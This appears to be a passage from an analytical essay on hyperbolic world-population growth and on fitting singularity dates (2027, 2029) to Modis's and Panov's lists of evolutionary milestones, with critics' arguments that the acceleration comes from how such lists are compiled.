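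(The constants printed with their computer simulation also can't be the ones that produced its near-perfect fit. Run forward from the year 1, they give about a billion people in 1500 and an infinite population around 1600.)

### How special is the square?

Taagepera had written down the interaction of population and technology about two decades before others came up with a simpler version, and Korotayev and Malkov credit him with apparently being the first to suggest Kremer's reasoning. His equations leave the strength of each effect open:

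dN/dt = kTⁿN

dT/dt = hN^ψ T

Here k and h are constants, and n and ψ measure how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of the other. (Taagepera writes m for ψ.) Eliminating T makes dN/dt proportional to N^(1+ψ), so ψ is the feedback exponent b from the first section. The exponent n affects only the constant in front, so it doesn't matter how technology is measured. This is useful because nobody has a good way to measure technology over 1,500 years.

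The square appears only if ψ = 1, meaning that inventions are proportional to population. In Taagepera's fit, ψ is 1.43. He suggests that a value above 1 would make sense if inventions depended on contact between inventors as well as their number. But a larger population may waste more effort on duplicate inventions, which would push ψ below 1.

Ideas may also get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer allows for this with a more general equation that he takes from earlier work by the economist Charles Jones:

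dT/dt = gN^ψ T^φ

With φ = 1, existing technology helps inventors just enough for a constant population to keep up a constant percentage rate of progress. With φ below 1, the same population makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Combining this equation with the Malthusian link between population and technology gives the feedback exponent

b = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The table shows some values, with land's share at one-third.

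| ψ | φ | b | What happens to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | N² growth, as in Kremer's simple model |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | N² growth again, although ideas get harder to find |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | superexponential; each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | barely superexponential |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | exponential, with no singularity |

An exact hyperbola requires ψ and φ to fall on one particular line. Superexponential growth only requires b to be above zero, which is a much looser condition. If ideas scale with headcount (ψ = 1), it holds for any φ above −2, so ideas can get a lot harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because better technology also brings more people to look for them. The date of the singularity, however, depends on the size of b. From the same population and growth rate, b = 0.17 puts the singularity six times as far away as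 b = 1 does.

Kremer's own estimates of b range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weights the intervals and whether the data end in 1960 or 1980. He advises treating them with caution because quite different values fit the data almost equally well. The estimates are fairly strong evidence that population growth was superexponential, but only weak evidence that it was proportional to the exact square of population.

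An exponent near 1 also doesn't prove that population size affects technological growth. With ψ = 0 and φ = 4, technology would accelerate by itself, population would follow, and the curve would look the same. Kremer uses modern data to rule this out. If φ were 4, each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century but didn't rise by another 1.5 percentage points during the twentieth. So φ is at most about 1, and ψ must then be roughly 1 or more to produce the historical curve. The argument is good if φ was much the same in ancient times as it is now.

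China and India have enormous populations but did not produce most modern inventions, which seems to contradict the headcount premise. Kremer answers that inventions cross borders, so the premise applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to each country separately. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire even though it did not invent most of the technology it uses. He also accepts that poor people may invent less because they have less to spare for it. But if land's share of output is one-third, a sudden increase in population, which lowers income, would reduce the total number of inventions only if inventiveness per person rose faster than the cube of income. Institutions matter too, but the model assumes that their effects average out over long periods.

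### The link that broke

A larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow further. The second effect stopped holding in the twentieth century, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer.

In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income at first, reaches a maximum, and then falls. The acceleration continues as long as population can keep up with technology. But the model limits how fast population can grow and not how fast technology can. Eventually technology pulls ahead, income rises past the point of maximum population growth, and population growth slows. The highest recorded growth rate for world population is about 2 percent a year. Kremer's slope of 0.524 gives that rate at about 3.8 billion people, which the world reached in the early 1970s. Growth had actually peaked about a decade earlier, but this isn't bad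 for a rough calculation, though the slope comes partly from the same years.

Korotayev and Malkov find the turning point at an income of roughly $3,000 to $3,500 per person in 1990 prices. Below that level, extra income mostly reduces deaths, and births may even rise, because a woman who lives to 40 can have more children than one who dies at 20. Above it, death rates can't fall much further, and births decline. Korotayev and Malkov add pensions to the reasons already given for the decline in births, and Kremer adds higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children.

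For the years 1 to 1973, the correlation between surplus and population growth is 0.96. Once world income per person passes about $3,700, it becomes −0.95. The second figure covers only about three decades, when surplus mostly rose and population growth mostly fell, so it would be strongly negative in any case. A comparison between countries is better evidence. Among countries with incomes above $3,500 per person in 1975, the richer ones had slower natural population growth.

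Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe the same reversal without any economics. In their equation the growth rate is proportional to e^(KN), and the N² law approximates this equation when K is small and positive. Around 1970 their best-fitting K changes from 0.072 to −0.032, so a larger population goes with slower growth instead of faster. But they fit K separately to each period, and the equation doesn't explain why K should change sign.

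Some researchers think the loop survived in another form. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, argues that when families became smaller, the feedback shifted from the number of people to their health, education and wealth, which make each person more likely to invent something. This is plausible, but he admits that this "human potential" is hard to quantify. It also has limits that population size didn't have, since a person's lifespan limits how long they can spend in school.

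Kremer didn't forecast a singularity. He notes that his equation would make population infinite in finite time without the demographic transition. After the transition, if φ is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate, the same assumptions about research imply that the growth rate of technology settles at ψ/(1−φ) times that rate. With the values that Kremer finds consistent with both ancient and modern growth, ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, technology grows twice as fast as population. If population stopped growing, technological progress would gradually slow toward zero, unless something other than extra people, such as better education or machines that do research, supplied the ideas.

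## How do lists of evolutionary milestones yield 2027 and 2029?

The other two dates that Korotayev compares with the population date come from lists of events. Each list starts billions of years ago and ends shortly before 2000. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few decades. If they keep shrinking in the same way, they reach zero in 2029 on one list and in 2027 on the other.

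### The two lists

Theodore Modis, a forecaster working in Geneva, published one of the lists in 2002 and a more popular version in 2003. Kurzweil plotted it in *The Singularity Is Near* as "Canonical Milestones". Modis began with the Big Bang, but Kurzweil preferred to begin with the origin of the Milky Way, which leaves 27 milestones. (The choice matters. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic evolution as slowing down in the first few billion years after the Big Bang, so the acceleration doesn't go back to the start of the universe.)

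The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented the other list at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003 and published it in 2005. It has 20 entries, numbered 0 to 19, which he calls phase transitions or biospheric revolutions.

| Modis's milestone | Years before 2000 | Panov's phase transition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, formation of the Earth | 4 billion | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
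| Cambrian explosion, land plants, first trees and reptiles | 430 million | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
| First primates, extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | Mammals replace the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution (farming) | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
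| Wheel, writing, Egypt and Mesopotamia | 4,907 | First states and writing | 4000–3000 BC |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | Printing, start of the modern period | 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 225 | Steam, electricity, mechanized industry | 1830–1840 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | End of the Communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 |

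Where Panov gives a range of dates, Korotayev uses the midpoint. Modis gives a single date even when an entry covers events that were far apart in time, such as the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles. Korotayev had strong doubts about both lists at first and began to take them seriously only after fitting curves to them. He still has "lots of complaints" about which milestones they include and how they describe and date them.

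Kurzweil's book also has a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which draws on a different set of events. Korotayev finds that set slightly more convincing, but he couldn't analyze it because Kurzweil doesn't make clear where the dates come from.

### From gaps to rates

Kurzweil's charts show the time from each event to the next, so their curves fall as history speeds up. Panov instead divided one by the number of years to the next event to get the milestone rate, in events per year. A gap of 1,000 years becomes a rate of 0.001, and a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02.

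This doesn't change the data, but it makes the pattern easier to recognize. The rate rises more and more steeply toward the present, much like population on the 1960 curve, and one can fit the same kind of equation to it.

Korotayev fitted the equation

y = C/(t* − t)^β

where y is the milestone rate and β is an exponent, equal to 1 for a pure hyperbola. For each trial value of t*, the method of least squares finds the best straight line on a log-log plot, and the best t* is the one whose line leaves the smallest gaps. For Modis's list this gives

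y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989

and for Panov's list

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

The industrial revolution in Modis's list shows how one point compares with the curve:

1. Modis puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000, in 1775. His next milestone (modern physics, radio, cars and airplanes) is 100 years before 2000, in 1900.
2. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year.
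3. Korotayev assigns this rate to the start of the gap. In 1775, 254 years remained until 2029.
4. Raising 254 to the power 1.003 gives about 258, and 2.054/258 is 0.00795.

That is almost exactly right, but other points fit less well. The gap after the first stone tools is 1.65 million years in the list, while the curve gives 1.12 million. The gap after the first mammals and dinosaurs is 71 million years in the list, while the curve gives 108 million. Modis's list yields 26 rates, one for each milestone except the last, which has no successor. These rates typically differ from the curve by about 20 percent.

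R² can be as high as 0.9989 despite errors of 20 percent because the line is fitted to the logarithms of the rates, and the rates rise more than a hundred-million-fold, from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. Errors of that size barely affect R² over such a wide range.

The fit also determines the year much less precisely than one would expect from its R². With the other constants held fixed, Modis's entry for 1900 alone gives a t* of 2001, and his entry for 1950 alone gives 2041. When all the milestones are used, moving t* from 2029 to 2045, Kurzweil's own date for the singularity, lowers R² by only about 0.00003.

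(Korotayev notes that 2029 is also a date Kurzweil himself gave in 2016. But that was his estimate of when people might start living forever, and he never calculated a singularity date from the milestones.)

### Panov's own answer was 2004

Panov had already calculated a singularity date from his list, by a different method. He assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, α, and wrote the date of transition number n as

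tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where T is the length of the whole series, 4 billion years. Taking logarithms gives

log(t* − tₙ) = log T − n log α

so the logarithm of the time left falls along a straight line as n goes up. Panov found α = 2.67, which means that each phase lasts about 37 percent as long as the previous one. His singularity date was 2004, which had already passed when he published the list in 2005.

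Korotayev's date for the same list is 23 years later. The methods can disagree partly because Panov's formula depends on how he numbers the transitions. Leaving one out would renumber every later transition, whereas in Korotayev's calculation it would change only the gap around the missing one. The date also depends on the period chosen, and slides by Korotayev (2017) give 2064 for human history alone.

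Some writers have overlooked the 2004 result. Akop Nazaretyan, a scholar of big history, presented Panov's work as part of a nearly unanimous finding that evolution becomes infinitely fast around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev corrects him, and adds that Panov later studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

Panov's formula also explains why a hyperbola fits. If each phase is shorter than the last by the same factor, the gap after any transition is a fixed fraction of the time left, namely 1 − 1/α. The milestone rate is then

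y = [α/(α − 1)]/(t* − t)

which is an exact hyperbola with β = 1. With α = 2.67, the top of the fraction is 1.6. So the curve requires only that the milestones be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time left. Whether history or the people who compile lists are responsible for that spacing is a separate question.

### How strong is the agreement?

Korotayev's case for the agreement starts with evidence that Modis and Panov worked independently. Both told him they hadn't known about each other's lists. Modis used 11 sources, all Western and in English. Panov used 30, of which 18 were by Russian scientists writing in Russian, 9 were Russian translations of Western works and 3 were in English. No source appears in both bibliographies. When Panov later published his list in English, he added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev took the dates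 from the earlier Russian version to avoid the overlap.

The lists also differ in length, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Neither Modis nor Panov had fitted this equation to his list. Yet the curves fitted to the two lists have nearly the same exponent (1.003 and 1.01), constant (2.1 and 1.9, rounded) and singularity date (2029 and 2027).

The 1960 population curve strengthens the argument because it has nearly the same exponent and date, but came more than 50 years earlier and from a different kind of data. If the same equation describes people, fossils and inventions, and gives almost the same date each time, then perhaps it reflects a general law. Korotayev concludes that simple and "sufficiently rigorous" regularities have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for a few billion years.

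However, the lists are much less independent than their different bibliographies suggest, because they mostly cover the same famous events. Both include the rise of oxygen, the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, fire, burial of the dead, art, farming, writing, the fall of Rome, printing and steam power. Only one of Panov's 20 transitions, the standardized stone tools of 400,000 years ago, has no obvious counterpart in Modis's list. Panov dates fire twice as far back as Modis does, but the other matching dates are usually within about a third of each other.

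The similar constants are weak evidence as well. In a list with even logarithmic spacing, C equals α/(α − 1), so it mainly measures how finely the compiler divides up the past. It can't be below 1, and it stays between 1.5 and 2 for any α from 2 to 3. The lists differ more than their values of C do, since the time left shrinks from one milestone to the next by a factor of about 2.1 on average in Modis's list and about 2.65 in Panov's.

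Milestones from the distant past can't help fix the dates. Moving t* by a thousand years would change the interval between the extinction of the dinosaurs and t* by less than 0.002 percent. The agreement on 2027 and 2029 therefore depends on the last few milestones. Both lists have an entry in 1950 and end in the 1990s, so they should give similar dates even if neither date is meaningful.

In a footnote to the 2025 version, Korotayev writes that he would not take the similarity between the t* values too seriously and that "there is a very high degree of coincidence here". He is more impressed that both exponents came out so close to 1.

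### A level and a rate

The population curve and the milestone curve have the same form, but population, N, is a level, while y is the rate at which milestones occur. The milestone quantity that corresponds to population is the total count so far, n, which grows far more slowly.

Korotayev sets out the difference in an appendix. If N = C/(t* − t), then the yearly gain in population is

dN/dt = C/(t* − t)²

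For the milestones it is the rate that follows the simple hyperbola:

dn/dt = C/(t* − t)

Adding up this rate over time gives the count:

n = A − C ln(t* − t)

where A is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows what happens each time the years left until t* halve, with C for the milestones set to 1.

| | Population | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Total | doubles | goes up by about 0.7 |
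| Gain per year | quadruples | doubles |

(Setting C to 1 may look odd when the fitted values are close to 2. The difference comes mostly from assigning each rate to the start of its gap, when the time left is longest. Alexey Fomin, who helped Korotayev with these calculations, found that using the middle of the gap brings C close to 1.)

The count also becomes infinite at t*, but so slowly that "explosion" seems the wrong word. Korotayev notes that Panov's α is close to e, about 2.718, and that using e simplifies the formula to n = ln(4 billion) − ln(2027 − t). This gives about 22 transitions one year before the singularity date and only about 39 one second before it. At that moment, Korotayev's population formula gives nearly 7 quintillion people.

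Korotayev and Panov treat n as an index of the planet's complexity, with each milestone adding one level. The history of life up to 1991 has 19 steps on this scale. If every step adds the same amount, complexity has grown only logarithmically, even though the steps came faster and faster. Growth resembling the population curve requires each step to multiply some quantity rather than add to it.

### Fomin's link between population and milestones

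Fomin argued in 2020 that each step does multiply something, namely the number of people. In the human part of Panov's list, he found that population grew by a similar factor between one transition and the next, somewhere around 2.8. The gaps between transitions shrank by a similar factor, and his estimates for both lie between 2.5 and 2.8. Panov's α of 2.67 is in the same range. (In slides from 2020, Korotayev credits the discovery of the population pattern to Sergey Kapitsa, in 1996.)

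Korotayev turns this into a short derivation:

1. If each transition multiplies population by α, then N = kαⁿ, where k is a constant.
2. Until the early 1970s, population also followed N = C/(2027 − t).
3. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives n = [ln(C/k) − ln(2027 − t)]/ln α.
4. The rate at which n changes is therefore dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(2027 − t).

If population grows hyperbolically, and by the same factor between transitions, the milestone rate must grow hyperbolically too, with the same singularity date. This also fits the feedback loop between population and inventions.

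Korotayev tests the link by comparing world population with the milestone rate in the human part of Panov's list, and finds a correlation of 0.997. He gets 0.992 with Leonid Grinin's list of purely technological transitions. Grinin lists almost twice as many transitions since the start of farming as Panov does, so the value of α is smaller, about 1.65. The multiplier α therefore depends on how many transitions the compiler recognizes, and its closeness to e in Panov's list probably has no deeper significance, though Panov left that question open.

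The correlation of 0.997 is also less informative than it looks. The rate for 1950 is nearly three times the rate for 1835 and about eight times the rate for 1500, while the earlier rates are all close to zero, so on linear axes the last three points largely determine the correlation. Any two quantities that follow hyperbolas with nearly the same t* will be strongly correlated, whatever caused them.

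Fomin's two findings also amount to one piece of evidence. On a hyperbola, population grows by the same factor by which the time left before the singularity shrinks, so population multiplies by a constant factor between transitions if and only if Panov's dates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The spacing is only roughly even. If population had followed the curve exactly, Panov's dates would imply growth by a factor of 3.8 between the cultural changes of 40,000 years ago and farming, but only 1.8 between the first great empires and the early Middle Ages.

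Another objection is that biological evolution and human history are separate processes. Population growth may speed up invention by adding inventors, but it can't explain why milestones sped up before there were people, and seven of Panov's transitions came before the first stone tools. Some other mechanism would have to produce the earlier part of the curve, and that part would have to join the human part without a visible break.

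Part of Korotayev's answer is that he expected one equation to describe both biological and social evolution reasonably closely, because he and the biologist Alexander Markov had already found that simple hyperbolic equations describe the growth of biodiversity quite well. That finding makes a similar shape plausible, but it doesn't show that a single process runs from bacteria to computers. He claims the close link between population and milestones only for what he calls the social phase of history. *Human Evolution in the Complexity Growth Perspective* (Korotayev, 2026) examines the period between the biological and social phases and how to divide it into stages.

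If Fomin is right that the milestone rate in human history depends on population, a singularity in 2027 is less likely. Population growth stopped being hyperbolic decades ago, so growth in the milestone rate should have stopped being hyperbolic too. Korotayev accepts this in his slides, where he expects the end of hyperbolic population growth to radically change how complexity and technology grow. This is one reason he reads the dates as signs of a turning point and doesn't expect a technological explosion.

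Surprisingly, Korotayev also co-wrote a paper with almost the opposite emphasis. *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, 2025) puts the probability "close to one" that people will create artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence) by 2027–2029 and that an era of technological singularity will begin. The reason given is that these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev expect the mechanism of human evolution to change fundamentally over a period of 15 to 20 years, in which it could take different paths. This doesn't strictly require the milestone rate to become enormous, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But the argument for near-certainty relies on a match between dates, which is the kind of evidence that Korotayev warns in his footnote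 against taking too seriously.

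## Is the milestone pattern a fact about history or about how lists are made?

Korotayev regards the even logarithmic spacing of the milestones as a feature of evolution and history. Kurzweil's critics have suspected since at least 2000 that it arises because the people who make the lists divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. If the critics are right, the singularity date depends on when somebody compiled the list, and the dates 2027 and 2029 are not evidence about the future.

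### How a habit produces a hyperbola

Someone who wants to show the whole history of life on one page, and also to include the Internet, can't use an ordinary timeline. Everything since the invention of farming would fit inside a pen stroke. A common solution is a logarithmic timeline, with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, all the same distance apart. In *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blogger named de Vries showed that scattering events evenly along such a line is enough to produce the acceleration in Modis's data. The algebra is the same as for Panov's shrinking phases, except that the year in which the compiler draws up the list, T, takes the place of t*. If each milestone is r times closer to T than the one before, the gap after it is always the same fraction of the time before T, and the milestone rate is

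y = [r/(r − 1)]/(T − t)

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and a singularity in the year the list is compiled, whatever the milestones are.

The same algebra also gives a value for the constant. Modis's list runs from 10 billion years to 5 years before 2000 in 26 steps, so the time before 2000 shrinks by an average factor of about 2.3 per step. With r = 2.3, the constant r/(r − 1) is about 1.8, while Korotayev's fitted value is 2.05. Part of the difference arises because the real list isn't perfectly even; with t* set to 2000, its actual gaps give about 1.9. The first date, the last date and the number of entries are therefore enough to estimate the constant to within 15 percent. They are also enough to explain the exponent near 1, which impressed Korotayev more than the matching dates did.

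The fit puts the singularity in 2029, whereas this explanation implies 2000, but the two years fit the data almost equally well. Setting t* to 2000 lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.9986, and the drop comes from a single gap, the 45 years between the milestones of 1950 and 1995. Without that gap, 2000 fits at least as well as 2029. Panov's own method gave 2004 for a list that he presented in November 2003. This close match to the compiler's own date supports the explanation, although one case could be luck.

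The derivation proves only that the habit would be enough to produce the pattern. If the real turning points of history were evenly spaced on the same scale, an unbiased compiler in 2000 would produce the same list.

### Singularities in 1900, 1540 and 1969

The two explanations make different predictions about lists compiled in other centuries. Suppose one person makes a list in 1900 and another makes one in 2000, and in both lists each milestone is half as far from the compiler's own present as the one before it (r = 2).

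| Milestones on the 1900 list | Milestones on the 2000 list | Years to the next milestone | Milestone rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 400 | 0.0025 |
| 1500 | 1600 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 1700 | 1800 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1800 | 1900 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1850 | 1950 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 1875 | 1975 | end of list | |

The first list follows 2/(1900 − t) exactly and the second follows 2/(2000 − t), so each compiler finds that the pace of history becomes infinite in the year the list was made.

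If the curve fitted to Modis's list were a law of history, it wouldn't depend on who compiled the list. A milestone in 1800 would come about 112 years before the next one, so an observer in 1900 would still have been waiting for the next milestone and would have had no reason to think that a singularity was close.

Several critics have made up lists of this kind. In *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), Lee imagines drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1906. He lists the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railroad (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12), and jokes that humans would transcend biology around 1945. He didn't fit a curve, but a pure hyperbola fitted to the logarithms of his gaps has its singularity around 1913, even closer to 1906.

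In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that a historian in 1525 might have noticed Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 48 + 24 + 12 + …, or 96 years, and history would converge in 1540.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that charts drawn in 3006 will still put it in the near future. Like Kurzweil, Kelly treats the growth as exponential, and he overstates the mathematics by claiming that any log-log graph has a singularity at time zero. That claim does hold for the lists in dispute, whose milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the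 compiler's present.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can hardly see past, and not to a point of infinity. That is a good definition, but it gives no reason to think that milestones can indicate when the horizon will arrive.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had asked more bluntly in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. Lanier writes that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the time, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also lists milestones that come at shorter and shorter intervals, namely 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, the antiwar movement, women's liberation, gay rights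 and animal rights. He writes that the expansion of moral concern seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969, and that people were depressed when it didn't come.

Lanier is right that choosing the points can produce almost any trend. But a charge of deliberate selection is weak against Modis and Panov, since neither had fitted Korotayev's equation to his list. A habit that compilers don't notice would explain the pattern better. Lee, Schmidhuber and Lanier, for their part, all knew what they were trying to demonstrate when they invented their lists. Their examples therefore show that such lists are easy to make, but not that historians in 1525 or 1906 would have made them.

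### Why R² is so high

The milestone pattern could come from how lists are made, even with an R² of 0.999, because the quantities on the two axes are not independent. The time from a milestone to the present includes the gap to the next milestone, so the gap can never be longer than that time. A milestone 10 billion years ago can be followed by a gap of billions of years, while one 100 years ago can be followed by a gap of at most 100 years. Plotting gaps (or their reciprocals, the rates) against time before the present therefore produces a trend even if the milestones are arbitrary.

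The enormous range of dates also makes the fit look good, because it hides large errors. Suppose somebody places each new milestone at a random moment between the last one and the present. The gaps are then random fractions of the time available, and many will be off the line by a factor of two or more. But if the list covers the same nine orders of magnitude as Modis's, a log-log plot of it will still have an R² of about 0.97.

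Using t* instead of the present changes little, because t* is only 29 years later in Korotayev's fit and most of the milestones are thousands to billions of years old. *A Cute Gimmick* points out that doubling or halving a value barely moves a point on a log-log chart. On an axis as long as the one for Modis's list, a factor of two is about 3 percent of the length. When de Vries plotted Modis's data on ordinary axes, a straight line had an R² of only 0.7. That still seemed surprisingly good for such rough data, although de Vries's "in-house statistician" objects to anything below 0.8.

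(Modis's list is more regular than a random one, since its rates typically differ from the curve by only about 20 percent. So the random model isn't the whole explanation. Something has kept the milestones from bunching up, and it could be either history or the compiler.)

A dispute from 2005 illustrates the problem with measuring time back from the present. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that it implied major inventions were arriving about a week apart, which they obviously weren't.

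Drum could have obtained almost any interval he liked, because the interval depends only on how close to the present he extends the line. If the gap after each milestone is half the time from that milestone to the present, a milestone from two weeks ago is followed by a gap of one week, and one from two hours ago by a gap of one hour.

Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot. The chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't continue into the future. He wrote that to forecast, one should plot the trend against ordinary time, and that an exponential or even double exponential trend never reaches a mathematical singularity. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it also means that the chart can't date a singularity. Korotayev avoids this problem by measuring time back from a fitted date,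 t*, which can lie in the future, but his fit is hardly better than one that uses the year 2000.

### Forgetting and lumping

Schmidhuber suggests that compilers may space events like this, even when they aren't deliberately using a logarithmic timeline, because of how memory works. Perhaps people, and whole societies in their history books, give the same amount of space to intervals that get exponentially longer as they go back in time. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much room as the period from four to eight. He thinks this would also explain why there have always been prophets who believed that the end was near.

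Schmidhuber raises this question about his own list. The list begins with the spread of modern humans from Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and each later entry halves the time left until 2040. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10 percent. The entry for eight lifetimes before 2040 falls in 1400, so the allowance is 64 years or a little more either way. He assigns to this entry the largest empire in history, Chinese and European voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance, Western printing, the Reformation and the start of the scientific revolution. Some of these are a century or more away from 1400. The Mongol Empire was at its height in the thirteenth century, and the Reformation began in 1517. Schmidhuber warns readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see 2040. He left the question about memory open and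 raised it again in Schmidhuber (2012).

Modis (2025) also takes the problem seriously. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* reprints a passage he got into a 2012 book over the editor's vehement objections. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember Facebook or the Internet in a thousand years. If importance fades with distance in time, he wrote, that alone would be enough to explain the pattern.

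He argues that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six milestones from the Renaissance onward, and historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the highest importance from so short a period. He also doubts that recent milestones have gone unrecognized, because people saw the importance of the Internet and AI immediately.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge of forgetting, but compilers can also lump events together without forgetting any of them. De Vries says that someone in 1600 would have listed as many earthshaking events from the previous century as we list for the twentieth. Today's compilers would probably reduce them all to "the Reformation". Modis's Renaissance entry combines the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method, which together took well over a century to appear.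 His entry for 1950 combines nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, which span about 15 years. If he had divided the Renaissance as finely as the twentieth century, it would have supplied several milestones.

Lumping events together can also straighten the recent end of the curve. *A Cute Gimmick* asks why Kurzweil counts "telephone, electricity, radio" as one event when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Separate entries would be about 15 years apart and would not fit the line. For comparison, the curve fitted to Modis's list predicts a gap of about 70 years after a milestone in 1885. Lee thinks one could even argue that major inventions have arrived every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution, with no acceleration, though that also depends on what he counts as major.

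Modis's procedure itself uses the logarithmic scale. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024) describes the original canonical milestones as mostly clusters of events, drawn from 13 sources (Korotayev counts 11). The 2025 paper, which he says follows the same approach, starts with 128 events since the domestication of fire and sorts them into time bins that get geometrically wider further back. The peaks of the resulting clusters become 14 canonical milestones. Two events 50 years apart may therefore stay separate in the twentieth century but will merge in the Stone Age. This makes it hard for two milestones to be close together on a logarithmic scale, which is probably one reason his spacing is more regular than chance would produce.

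### Independent lists with a shared habit

The best defense of the milestone pattern is that many people have found it. Modis and Panov worked separately and from different sources. After complaints that he included only points that fitted his line, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists together, including ones based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar. The events still got closer together toward the present. It is therefore very unlikely that one person's taste or dishonesty produced the acceleration.

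Combining independent lists averages out individual errors, such as a wrong date or one compiler's special interest in orangutans, but it doesn't reduce an error that comes from a habit all the compilers share. If fifteen people take photographs from the same hilltop, the nearest trees will look biggest in all fifteen. Schmidhuber notes that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary. So are Modis and Panov. Both were looking back from about the year 2000, which is all they need to have in common for the algebra to give them similar dates.

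The fifteen lists are also tied to Modis's work. Thirteen are source lists he had collected, and the other two are his own. For the 2025 paper he contacted more than 100 Nobel laureates, but this provided little independent checking. The four scientists who contributed specific milestones had first seen his list, and each suggested only one or two additions. Another 25 events came from ChatGPT, with his corrections, and a chatbot trained on modern writing will tend to reproduce modern ideas of what matters.

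### What a fair test would require

The acceleration is still real. Technology has clearly changed faster in the past two centuries than it did in the Stone Age, and Kremer's population growth rates, which don't depend on a list of milestones, rose a hundredfold between the Paleolithic and the early modern period. De Vries had argued in an earlier post that population growth could explain the acceleration in Kurzweil's events over the last two thousand years, and still suspected that it was the main cause for that period, with list-making adding to the effect. How much each contributes remained an open question, and de Vries doubted that such sparse and arbitrary data were worth analyzing to settle it. A list compiled around 2000 can't separate the two causes, because both make the milestones more closely spaced toward 2000.

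One improvement would be for researchers to decide, before looking at the dates, what counts as a milestone, which sources to search, and how close together two events must be to count as one. That last rule would have to be the same for every period. People who don't know the hypothesis should then select the events. Modis partly does this with his "major" milestones, which are events that appear at least twice in his data. Of the 128 events, 56 qualify, and they give nearly the same results. But counting mentions measures agreement among modern authors, and a shared habit in choosing events would also make them agree. Even under a strict rule, the evidence would be uneven, since we know far less about any given century of the Paleolithic than about the nineteenth century.

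A sharper test would be to fit the same curve to chronologies and universal histories written in, say, 1700, 1800 and 1900. The 1900 lists should give a singularity date of roughly 2029 if the acceleration follows a law with a fixed date, but roughly 1900 if it comes from compilers' habit of dividing the recent past more finely. Those dates are so far apart that even a fit with an error of several decades could distinguish them. Cutting off a modern list at 1900 wouldn't work, because its compiler chose how finely to divide the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries from the viewpoint of 2000.

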